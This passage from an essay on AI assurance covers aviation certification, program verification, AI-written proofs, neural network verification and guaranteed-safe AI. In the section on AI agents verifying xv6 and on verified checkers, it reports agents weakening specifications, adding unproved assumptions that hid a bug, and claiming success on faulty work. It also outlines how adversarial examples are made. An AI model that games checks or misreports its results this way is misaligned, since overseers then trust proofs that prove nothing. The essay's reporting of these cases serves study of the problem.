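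Within those bounds, the committee replaces part of the missing paper trail with requirements on data, training and measured performance. Agreement has been slow. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its June 2026 publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. A study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is due in mid-2027.

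The European Union Aviation Safety Agency also acknowledges that refined requirements may not fully describe learned behaviour. It instead asks for evidence such as representative data, robustness tests and monitoring in service (EASA, 2026). The agency proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and a third issue of its guidance in June 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it planned a second proposal in 2026 that would fit the specifications into the rules for each part of aviation.

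The US FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance." The FAA's first AI safety roadmap, released in August 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the roadmap's warning that continued adaptation could weaken a system's original safety profile. According to a passage quoted by Unmanned Airspace, the need to assure every new version also limits how often developers can update learned AI, so certification itself makes designs more stable.

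*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, still recommends developing new standards and certification processes for AI. The authorities have made more progress on starting with fixed models in less critical roles than on working out how to certify a learned component at level A.

### When one record says something about another

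The safety record of jetliners is evidence about another technology's reliability only if that technology is similar enough for the record to apply, or can build up a comparable record of its own. Reactors and neural networks are not similar enough to jetliners, so they would need their own records.

Confirming a failure rate from operating experience takes enough units in use for that rate to show up in the data. The number needed depends on the claim, and 400 reactors could support a modest one. The design also has to stay stable, or the operating hours are split across different designs. A popular AI model can get an enormous amount of use, but its developer may replace it within months.

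Failures also have to be noticed. An airliner crash is obvious, and investigators sometimes spend years searching the sea floor for the wreckage, but a wrong answer from a language model may look right to the person who asked. If users notice only one failure in ten, developers can't learn from the rest.

Finally, society has to tolerate the early losses. Airliners became safe partly because people kept flying while the industry learned from fatal crashes. Passengers also kept boarding river steamboats while boilers burst. Nobody would accept a series of meltdowns in order to get better reactors, and the same is true of any AI failure that could harm a whole country.

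When a technology can't meet these conditions, Downer suggests preparing for failure rather than relying on a calculation that it won't happen. A 1957 American study examined what a major reactor accident would do. A 1975 study concluded that such accidents were too improbable to merit attention, and official planning followed it. Downer would bring back studies of what an accident would do and reconsider building several reactors on one site, where an accident at one can endanger the others.

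### The nuclear comparisons that people make about AI

Much of the writing that compares AI with nuclear technology doesn't depend on reliability. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern early attempts to control the atomic bomb, rivalry between states, or international bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency.

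One often-cited case is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Some researchers conclude that countries will also reject AI agreements that lock in a rival's lead. This lesson could be right even though neural networks and reactors fail in completely different ways. But it rests on one historical case, and nobody can find out what would have happened under a different plan.

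Hatz argues that nuclear comparisons can be useful without close similarity, because they supply concepts, warnings and examples of bold proposals. This is convincing for diplomacy but less so for newer works that borrow from the regulation of nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Wasil and colleagues, for instance, want AI developers to demonstrate that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance, which is a central requirement of nuclear regulation. If Downer is right, AI regulators would be copying a requirement that the nuclear industry has never been able to show it meets for meltdowns.

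Ortega (2025) recommends incident reporting like that used in aviation and nuclear power, and this practice is easier to transfer. Developers can learn from a near miss without knowing how often near misses happen, as long as somebody notices it and the next model is similar enough for the lesson to apply.

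## Proofs that programs are correct

Unlike testing or service experience, a proof can cover inputs that a program has never received. Critics argued in 1979 and again in 1988 that such proofs would never work for real software, and enough time has passed to compare their arguments with what happened.

### What a proof consists of

Suppose a program multiplies *a* by *b* through repeated addition. It starts with a total of 0 and a count of 0. As long as the count is less than *b*, it adds *a* to the total and 1 to the count. Then it stops and reports the total.

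The *precondition* states what must hold at the start, which here is that *b* is a whole number and not negative. The *postcondition* states what must hold at the end, which is that total = *a* × *b*. Between them comes the *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true however often the program goes round the loop. A suitable one is

total = *a* × count, and count ≤ *b*.

The proof then has three steps.

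- At the start the total and the count are both 0, so the invariant holds.
- If it holds before a round, the new total is *a* × count + *a*, which equals *a* × (count + 1), as the invariant requires. A round begins only if the count is below *b*, so the new count is at most *b*.
- The program stops only when the count is no longer below *b*. By the invariant, the count is then exactly *b*, so the total is *a* × *b*.

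The count rises by 1 in each round, so the program does eventually stop. These few lines cover every permitted pair of numbers.

But the proof is about ideal whole numbers. Many computers would store the total in 32 bits, which can hold numbers up to about 4.3 billion. If someone multiplies 100,000 by 100,000, the total overflows and the program reports a wrong answer. A proof that accounted for the storage size would have exposed this.

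Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, published a logic for proving programs correct in 1969. He hoped people would eventually prove the correctness of a program, the hardware, and the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions. In a passage quoted in Communications of the ACM, he expected that only the reliability of the electronics would then limit confidence in the results.

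### The objection that nobody would read the proofs

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They began by observing that mathematicians become confident in a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, found other versions and used the result. Publication isn't enough, since many published proofs contain mistakes. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw.

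De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would read a proof that a program is correct. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof. The proof would be too dull for anyone to read, so he would have to believe it blindly. In any case, they expected that the verifier would never report success, because they believed anything people build of that size and complexity has faults.

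They also denied that success with small programs would carry over to large ones. A textbook algorithm has a short specification that stays the same for decades, but real software, such as the French national railway's payroll system with more than 3,000 pay rates, has long and peculiar specifications that keep changing. They saw no reason to think that a proof would survive a change to a single line of the program. Finally, people start with an informal idea of what they want, so no formal proof can cover the step from that idea to the specification.

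In 1979, Lipton and his co-authors could point out that nobody had verified a working system. A few years later, the survey *Program Verification* described a verified computer-network interface of more than 4,200 lines of code. But many researchers believe that the 1979 paper reduced funding for the field and kept students away from it. In *discussion about proving again* (2022), Lipton still argues that mathematical proof is not suited to huge, complicated statements about the correctness of real systems.

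### The objection that a proof is not about a machine

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different argument in *Program verification* (1988). One can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is part of a chain of physical causes, and no proof can guarantee what a physical object will do. He concluded that completely reliable verification was "not even a theoretical possibility".

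The reaction was furious. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, accused Fetzer of misrepresenting the field by claiming it aimed for an absolute guarantee. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) points out that physicists also prove theorems about models and use them successfully to predict what real objects will do. He thinks Fetzer refuted only people who believe verification makes testing unnecessary. The two sides may have disagreed less than it seemed, since Fetzer later wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

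Some people claimed too much, however. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes one case in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), his history of the field. In the 1980s, a British defence laboratory developed a microprocessor called VIPER, which its promoters advertised as mathematically proved. Avra Cohn, who had worked on the proof at Cambridge, explained publicly how little of the chip it covered. A company that had bought rights to VIPER sued the Ministry of Defence over the claims but went into liquidation before a court could decide what counts as a proof.

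According to *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, a Times Higher Education review of MacKenzie's book, delays and expense also made formally verified systems unpopular with customers, just as people began to worry more about computer security.

### A compiler and a kernel

Proof assistants made it unnecessary for anyone to read the proofs. A person constructs a proof with one of these programs, which checks every step. The checking code can be small, and it is the same for every proof, so many users have a chance to find a mistake in it. De Millo and colleagues had considered automation, but mainly as a machine that would find proofs by itself, which is much harder than checking a proof that someone supplies.

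Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France used the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq) to develop CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C. They proved that the machine code it generates behaves as the C program specifies. In 2009 Leroy reported that the project had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. About 14% of those lines were the compiler, 10% defined the languages involved, and 76% were proof.

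In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah provided an outside check with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If one version printed a different number from the rest, its compiler was probably at fault. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs that developers hadn't known about, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without a warning.

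CompCert did much better. Yang and colleagues found errors in it too, but only in parts the proof didn't cover. About six processor-years of testing revealed no wrong translation in the verified parts. Two of the errors arose because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor didn't limit the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could produce instructions that the processor doesn't have. Paulson takes the evidence as a sign that people don't find bugs in verified code.

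The second landmark was seL4, a microkernel whose developers in Sydney completed the main proof in 2009. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system. It shares out memory and passes messages between programs, but leaves jobs such as storing files to less privileged software. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives seL4's size as about 10,000 lines of C, with a 3,000-line specification and more than 100,000 lines of proof. The work took roughly 20 person-years.

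The 2009 proof showed that the C code never does anything the specification forbids. It depended on the correctness of the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines written directly in machine instructions. For some processors, researchers later removed the dependence on the compiler by checking the machine code against the C. Gerwin Klein, who led the verification, told Paulson that the team still tests timing, unverified configurations of the kernel, and whether the functions the kernel offers to other programs are what people intended.

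### Designing a program for its proof

Both teams wrote new programs with the proof in mind, rather than proving an existing compiler or kernel correct. Leroy's group wrote CompCert in Coq's own language and divided the translation into many small steps, each with its own proof. The seL4 developers first built a prototype in Haskell, a language close to mathematical notation. Their C version avoids features that are hard to reason about and responds to device interrupts only at a few chosen points. Otherwise the proof would have had to allow for an interruption between any two instructions.

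Sometimes designers can avoid verifying the hardest part. A compiler must decide which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots, and good methods for this are complicated. Leroy let an unverified program make the decisions and proved only that a simpler program would reject bad decisions. Similarly, checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) applies the same idea to solvers, programs that search for answers to large logical problems. Verified checkers examine each answer, so users don't have to trust the solver.

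This design works only if someone can define a correct answer precisely and a simple program can recognise one. Solving a sudoku meets both conditions, but deciding whether a photograph contains a pedestrian meets neither.

Part of the difficulty of verifying seL4 and CompCert, then, lay in the design of the software itself, and designing them for verification removed that part. Until 2026, this did not help a company that wanted assurance about the kernel it already used.

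### Proofs written by AI

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software more to the effort of writing proofs by hand than to any limitation of the theory. Language models have started to reduce that effort. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the reasoning to automatic solvers, whereas Lean users usually write out more of it. On an older test that required only proofs in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

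These scores are a year old, and most of the problems are small. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of whole software projects, gives credit only when an agent satisfies every specification in a project. Easy specifications can inflate a partial score, and one unproved specification may hide a bug.

Models can also prove parts of seL4. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), researchers gave a small model 105 theorems from the project, and it proved one. After they trained it on worked proofs and supplied relevant context, it proved 57. Humans had already stated the theorems, and stating them is a large part of the work.

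In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a Unix-like teaching operating system from MIT with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. It is among the largest systems verified mainly by AI agents, and it wasn't designed to be verified. They changed its code only to fix bugs and make a few minor adjustments. Their proof covers the machine code, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. It also accounts for eight processor cores running at once and for power cuts at any moment.

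| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (2009) | about 5,900 | about 32,000 | 3 person-years |
| seL4 | about 10,000 | over 100,000 | about 20 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 | 1.27 million, including specifications | at most 0.6 person-years |

The last figure assumes that both researchers worked on nothing else for the 102 days the project took. At that rate, one person-year covers about 12,000 lines of code, compared with 500 for seL4, so each line took about 1/24 of the human effort. This leaves out the price of running the agents. The proofs also cover different things. Later proofs about seL4 show that one process can't leak data to another in certain configurations, but the xv6 proof doesn't.

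Verifying Linux, which has roughly 40 million lines of code, would take about 3,400 person-years even at the xv6 rate, and about 80,000 at the seL4 rate. Both estimates assume that the work grows in proportion to the code, which De Millo and colleagues denied.

The agents easily produced a lot of output, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to watch closely what the agents were proving. Some agents weakened a specification to make a proof easier. One changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption, which hid a bug the agent hadn't noticed. Late in the project, the researchers learned that their theorem about power cuts was worthless because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

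*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports similar experiences among the developers of its checkers. Agents reported success on faulty work, and in one case a comparison passed because the file names were wrong and nothing was compared. One remedy is to prevent the agent from changing the theorem it has to prove. *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V* (2026) describes a system that sets in advance what the agent must prove about a piece of database software, then checks that the proof skips no steps and applies to the code that will run.

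A program can also meet a fixed specification and still be useless. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a language in which a person writes only the specification, and an AI model writes the program and its proof. GPT-6 Astra produced three verified programs in 33 minutes for about $47, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 took 21 hours and cost $1,026. But the proofs guaranteed only that the answers were correct, and GPT-6 Astra's programs ran 300 to 400 times slower than Claude Fable 5.1's. Two of the slower programs couldn't finish their test workloads in a reasonable time.

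### How the two objections have fared

De Millo and colleagues were right that program proofs would be long and unreadable. The xv6 proof has about 190 lines for each line of code, nearly three times the ratio in their imaginary example. But its length doesn't make it worthless, as they expected it would, because Rocq checks the whole development in about 81 minutes and nobody has to read most of it.

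The 1979 paper's point about change is also much weaker now. After each change to the xv6 code, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. Better tools made it possible to verify an almost unchanged system, so this part of the difficulty came from the methods. It still took thirty years to get from the 1979 paper to the seL4 proof, and another seventeen to get to xv6.

Specifications remain difficult. To understand the main xv6 theorem, a reader has to understand 4,627 lines of definitions and a separate model of the processor. About 1,600 of those lines describe what may appear on the screen, and nearly all the rest describe memory and devices. De Millo and colleagues had warned that specifications of real systems are often about as long as the systems themselves. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that revising specifications took longer than any other part of the work. They had to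 learn what to specify by watching proofs fail, much as Brooks had said that clients have to try a program before they can specify it.

The xv6 theorem also does not fully prove that the system works. It restricts what the system may print when someone types certain commands, but a computer that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore ran the system to confirm that it responds.

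Fetzer's objection is logically sound, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than he drew. No proof can show that a model matches a machine, so people have to test the match, but they can make the untested part smaller. The first seL4 proof relied on a compiler, whereas the xv6 proof starts from the official model of RISC-V, the family of processors that xv6 runs on. That model contained a mistake, which let one processor core restore memory access that another had just withdrawn. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the mistake because it blocked their proof.

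In another case the model was more reliable than the tests. The proof exposed a bug that would make xv6 fail on hardware that follows the RISC-V standard. Nobody had noticed it because developers had tested xv6 only on QEMU, a program that imitates a computer, and QEMU starts in a different mode from the one the standard prescribes.

A program proved correct can still fail because of the hardware it runs on. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of some memory chips can change the data in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes ideal memory can't rule this out. But boilermakers also rely on formulas that assume ideal cylinders, and they test the real cylinders as well.

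For some tasks, nobody can yet write the specification or the model that a proof would need. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, discusses a proposal to require proof that the DNA a synthesis machine makes is safe for humans. Someone would first have to define "safe" and model what any stretch of DNA does in a human body. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. An AI model that writes proofs easily would not remove that obstacle, because nobody knows how to state the theorem.

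## Proofs about neural networks

A trained network is also a program, and some theorems about it are easy to state even though nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like. A typical theorem is that no input within a certain region produces a forbidden output. For a network that helps steer a drone, the region might contain every situation in which another aircraft is close and directly ahead, and the forbidden output might be "carry on". Nobody can test every input in such a region, because there are infinitely many. But a network only multiplies, adds and applies a simple nonlinear function, and people can reason about all three operations.

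In most networks that people have verified, the extra step is the *ReLU*, short for rectified linear unit. After a unit adds up its weighted inputs, it passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. So ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0.

### A network with two units

Imagine a network that controls the temperature of a room. Its input, *x*, is the number of degrees by which the room is too warm, and is negative if the room is too cold. One unit sets the cooling and the other sets the heating:

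cooling = ReLU(*x*), heating = ReLU(−*x*), total power = cooling + heating.

Suppose *x* always lies between −10 and 10 and the wiring can carry 15 units of power. We want to prove that the network never demands more.

The method that takes the least computation is to replace each number with an interval. Since *x* lies between −10 and 10, the cooling and the heating each lie between 0 and 10, so their total lies between 0 and 20. This bound is correct, but it doesn't rule out 16, so the attempt fails. The real maximum is 10. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two intervals as unrelated and allows for full heating and full cooling at once, which would require a room that is both too hot and too cold.

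Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If *x* is zero or more, the heating is off and the cooling is at most 10. If *x* is zero or less, the cooling is off and the heating is at most 10. The total is at most 10 in both cases, which completes the proof.

We can also avoid the split by using straight lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. Between −10 and 10, the cooling never exceeds (*x* + 10)/2 and the heating never exceeds (10 − *x*)/2. These bounds add up to exactly 10 because *x* cancels out. Carrying bounds of either kind through a network layer by layer is called *bound propagation*. Linear bounds are usually much tighter than plain intervals, but each layer still adds some slack, so people often have to split cases in deep networks as well.

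### Why the cases multiply

A ReLU unit is on when its total input is positive and off otherwise. Each unit that could be in either state doubles the number of cases, so *n* such units can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether any permitted input to a neural network leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. A suggested input is easy to check by running the network, but finding one that leads to a forbidden output is, in general, at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

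Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle of the type known as 3-SAT is a list of conditions such as "A or B or C", and the solver has to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + C))

equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. Build one such piece for each condition and add up the results. With 50 conditions, the network can output 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, along with thousands of other problems that people have failed to solve quickly for decades. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

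If they are right, every exact method will be extremely slow on some networks. But the theorem doesn't show that any particular network is hard, and developers don't train networks to encode logic puzzles. Even networks that do encode them can be manageable. A yearly competition for verification tools includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and in 2026 four tools solved them all. Puzzles of that size are easy for modern solvers, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many for the tools to have tried each one.

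The theorem also applies only to methods that always give a definite answer. A tool that may return "don't know", as the interval calculation did, can be fast on any network. Developers can also choose networks that are easier to verify.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The first networks of practical interest that anyone verified belonged to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers had worked out the right advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft electronics. They then trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes as input the distance and angle to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left".

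Earlier tools could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues extended a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities so that it split a ReLU unit only when unavoidable. After they split about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined the state of all the others. They proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table.

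The 166 questions they answered took about ten days of computing, nearly an hour and a half each on average, and another five ran out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools answered all 186 questions in the standard ACAS Xu set, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. PyRAT, a French tool, took about two seconds or less on each of the first 28. Some of the gain comes from faster hardware, but the networks are the same, so the difficulty with them lay largely in the methods.

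### Adversarial examples

Most verification of image classifiers concerns *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. One example is the 2013 image of a school bus that a network no longer recognised as a school bus after it was altered. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error. To make an adversarial example, an attacker can use the same algorithm but leave the weights alone and change each pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the error. Each change can be too small to see, but the effects add up. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if changing each one moves a unit's total by 0.001, together they move it by about 3.

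Researchers proposed many defences, but most were later broken. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied mainly on making the slopes hard to calculate, and the three researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The inventors had tested their defences against known attacks, which shows only that those attacks fail.

A proof of robustness would rule out unknown attacks too. In the definition most people use, from Katz and colleagues, a network is robust at an image, for a distance δ, if it assigns the same label to every image whose pixel values all lie within δ of the original's. Complete specifications that fit in one sentence are very rare in machine learning, which probably explains why so much research is about this one.

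### Branch and bound, and a yearly competition

The best tools for checking robustness now combine bound propagation with *branch and bound*. Such a tool first calculates linear bounds for the whole region. If these rule out the forbidden output, the proof is finished. Otherwise the tool splits the problem in two, often by treating one ReLU unit as on in one half and off in the other, and calculates new bounds for each half. It drops each part it has proved safe and continues until no part is left, it finds a real counterexample, or time runs out. Graphics processors can handle many parts at once.

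Researchers have compared their tools at VNN-COMP, an annual competition in neural network verification, since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven in 2026. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. The table shows some of the 2026 results for the winner, α,β-CROWN. A question counts as settled if the tool proved that the network has the property being tested or found a counterexample.

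| Networks | Weights and other parameters | Questions | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Classifiers for TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| Classifiers for CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

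The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the questions in the three middle rows and left out easy ones, so these rates are lower than they would be for randomly chosen images. VGG-16 looks easier to verify than networks a fiftieth of its size because its questions are less demanding, with some allowing an attacker to change only one pixel. The difficulty therefore depends at least as much on the size of the region as on the size of the network. The practical limit of a few thousand neurons given in *Bounding the Black Box* is too pessimistic for small regions, but it may be about right for questions as broad as those about ACAS Xu.

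Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because they multiply varying quantities by each other, not only by fixed weights. The ones in the table have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 of their properties. But the α,β-CROWN team had mostly left out properties with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool could claim this without being caught. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere.

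Even the winning tool gave one wrong answer, on a set of networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Verification tools are complicated programs and have bugs. Rounding is also a problem, because a proof may hold for exact arithmetic but fail on a real computer, where the order of additions can change the last digits. Ladner and colleagues want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check. Users of proof assistants already work this way.

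The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect answers. Its developer describes it as "vibe-coded", meaning he had AI write the code. It finished less than 3% behind a tool several universities had developed over many years, so AI may speed up this kind of work considerably.

### The gap to the largest models

From ACAS Xu to VGG-16, the number of weights in the largest verified networks grew about ten-thousandfold. However, VGG-16 was already three years old in 2017 and entered the competition in 2022. Developers of the largest commercial models mostly keep their sizes secret, but Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. By this crude measure, verified networks have grown about as fast as the largest models but are still thousands of times smaller.

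The comparison overstates what verifiers can do because it mixes broad questions with very narrow ones. The small vision transformers in the table are closer in design to a language model, and Kimi K2 is 13 million times as large as the biggest of them.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to show that very small changes to the numbers encoding the input text would not change a language model's next word. The researchers used a real but old model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from 2019. At a radius of 0.002, they succeeded for 40% of 50 samples. But their bounds include a safety factor that they chose by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, the success rate was 54%, but some of the results were wrong, so they raised the factor to 2. They then found no errors in 450 checks, which is good evidence but not a proof.

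### Guarantees by majority vote

*Randomised smoothing* gives up some certainty so that it can work with networks of any size. Instead of classifying an image once, the user adds random noise to it many times, runs the network on every noisy copy and takes the most common label. A small change to the original image barely affects the mixture of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved exactly how large a change the vote can withstand:

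radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p* is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. If σ is 0.5 and 84% of the copies agree, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1 and the radius is about 0.5.

Nobody can measure *p* exactly, so the user has to estimate it from a sample. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, she can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.99993. This is the rule of three with 6.9 in place of 3, because she wants 99.9% confidence instead of 95%. The guarantee has up to one chance in a thousand of being wrong, and it covers the voting procedure, not the network on its own. The calculation doesn't use the weights, so a bigger network only makes each run take more computation. But running a network 100,000 times for each image is far too slow for a car that has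 to react at once.

The radius measures the total change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A photograph given to VGG-16 contains 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. An attacker with a radius of 0.5 who spreads the change evenly can change each number by 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

The table compares early and later results. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet is a set of larger photographs of a thousand kinds. On CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

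| Images classified correctly despite the attacker | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, proved for every possible attack | 22–32% (2018) | 35% (2026) |
| CIFAR-10, tested against known attacks | 46% (2018) | 74% (2024) |
| ImageNet, randomised smoothing with radius 0.5 | 49% (2019) | 71% (2022) |

In the first row, the early figures come from Wong and colleagues and from Gowal and colleagues, and the later one comes from networks that Kaulen supplied for VNN-COMP. A specially designed type of network had already reached about 40% by 2022. The figures for known attacks come from Madry and colleagues and from Bartoldson and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues achieved the first smoothing result. Carlini and colleagues achieved the second by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification.

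Proofs have therefore improved much less than resistance to known attacks. A better attack may lower the 74% figure. But the low proved figure also reflects the methods, because developers have to train networks in a way that makes them less accurate to keep the bounds tight enough for a proof. Kaulen's networks classify about 57% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 94% for the network that withstood known attacks on 74% of images. For a weaker attacker, who may change each number by at most 2/255, his best network classifies 84% of unaltered images correctly, and a tool can prove it robust on 66% of images.

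Proofs also take a lot of computation. For the six networks that Kaulen supplied, α,β-CROWN failed to resolve 5% of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each. Faster tools would raise the proved figures slightly, but most of the gap will remain unless developers find better ways to train verifiable networks.

### Properties that people can write down

Robustness to small changes is a convenient specification, but meeting it doesn't show that a car will drive safely. The specification assumes that the network labelled the original image correctly, and it covers only images close to the ones the testers chose. Fog, shadows and a different camera angle all change pixels by far more than 8/255.

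Researchers have tried to specify more realistic changes. One set of questions in VNN-COMP concerns a robot whose camera moves. The best tools settled 99 of 100, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. In another set, one network generates road images from a stated distance to the car in front, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The tools check whether the estimate is close to the stated distance, and the best of them settled 20 of 21 questions. This property is more useful, but it covers only images that the first network can generate, and nobody has proved that those resemble real roads.

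Networks that process language are even harder to verify. Two small networks in the competition classify sentences. One of them detects whether a user is asking if she is talking to a machine. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, converted the results into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them. They then asked whether the network labels every point in the box correctly. The best tools answered this for all 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. But a counterexample is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

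Even for ACAS Xu, the engineers did not get every requirement right the first time. One requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues found that 35 networks violated it, but this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. They did not verify that aircraft following the advice avoid each other, and left this for future work.

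Nobody has a specification for "does no harm". To write one, people would have to define harm and describe how an AI system's outputs lead to it through people, machines and events.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers propose to do this, at least for particular uses. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches with three parts.

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
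- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

For a power grid, the world model might be a set of equations for how current flows and how demand varies, and the specification might be that no line overheats. The verifier would have to show that the lines stay within their limits whatever the AI controller does. It could bound the behaviour of the network itself, or prove the correctness of a simpler program that blocks dangerous commands. The guarantee can be a full proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

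In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed using neural networks to learn how to do a task, then having AI tools extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which people can verify. Computer chips would run only programs that came with a proof of safety. DNA synthesis machines and drones would also require proofs, so a terrorist with a very capable AI model would be blocked at several points.

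Tegmark and colleagues tested the first step in 2024. They trained small networks on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and automatically converted the networks for 32 of those tasks into short Python programs. This shows that some networks contain rules that fit in a few lines. But programmers already knew how to write code for all 62 tasks. A network that recognises pedestrians is much less certain to contain a comparably short rule, and if the converted program has millions of lines, verifying it may be no easier than verifying the network.

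### Objections and replies

Critics of these plans point out that a proof applies only to a model of the world. This is Fetzer's objection again, and it is stronger here because the model has to include much more than a machine. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal tools to check the design of its landing computer. They could rule out certain design errors, but they had no proof that the parachute would open or that the rover would survive the descent.

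Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* states that the necessary detail depends on the specification and the use, and that the model should err on the side of caution where feasible. Bridge designers do this when they assume a stronger wind than anyone has recorded. They can choose a cautious figure because they know which forces act on a bridge and whether a higher or lower figure is safer.

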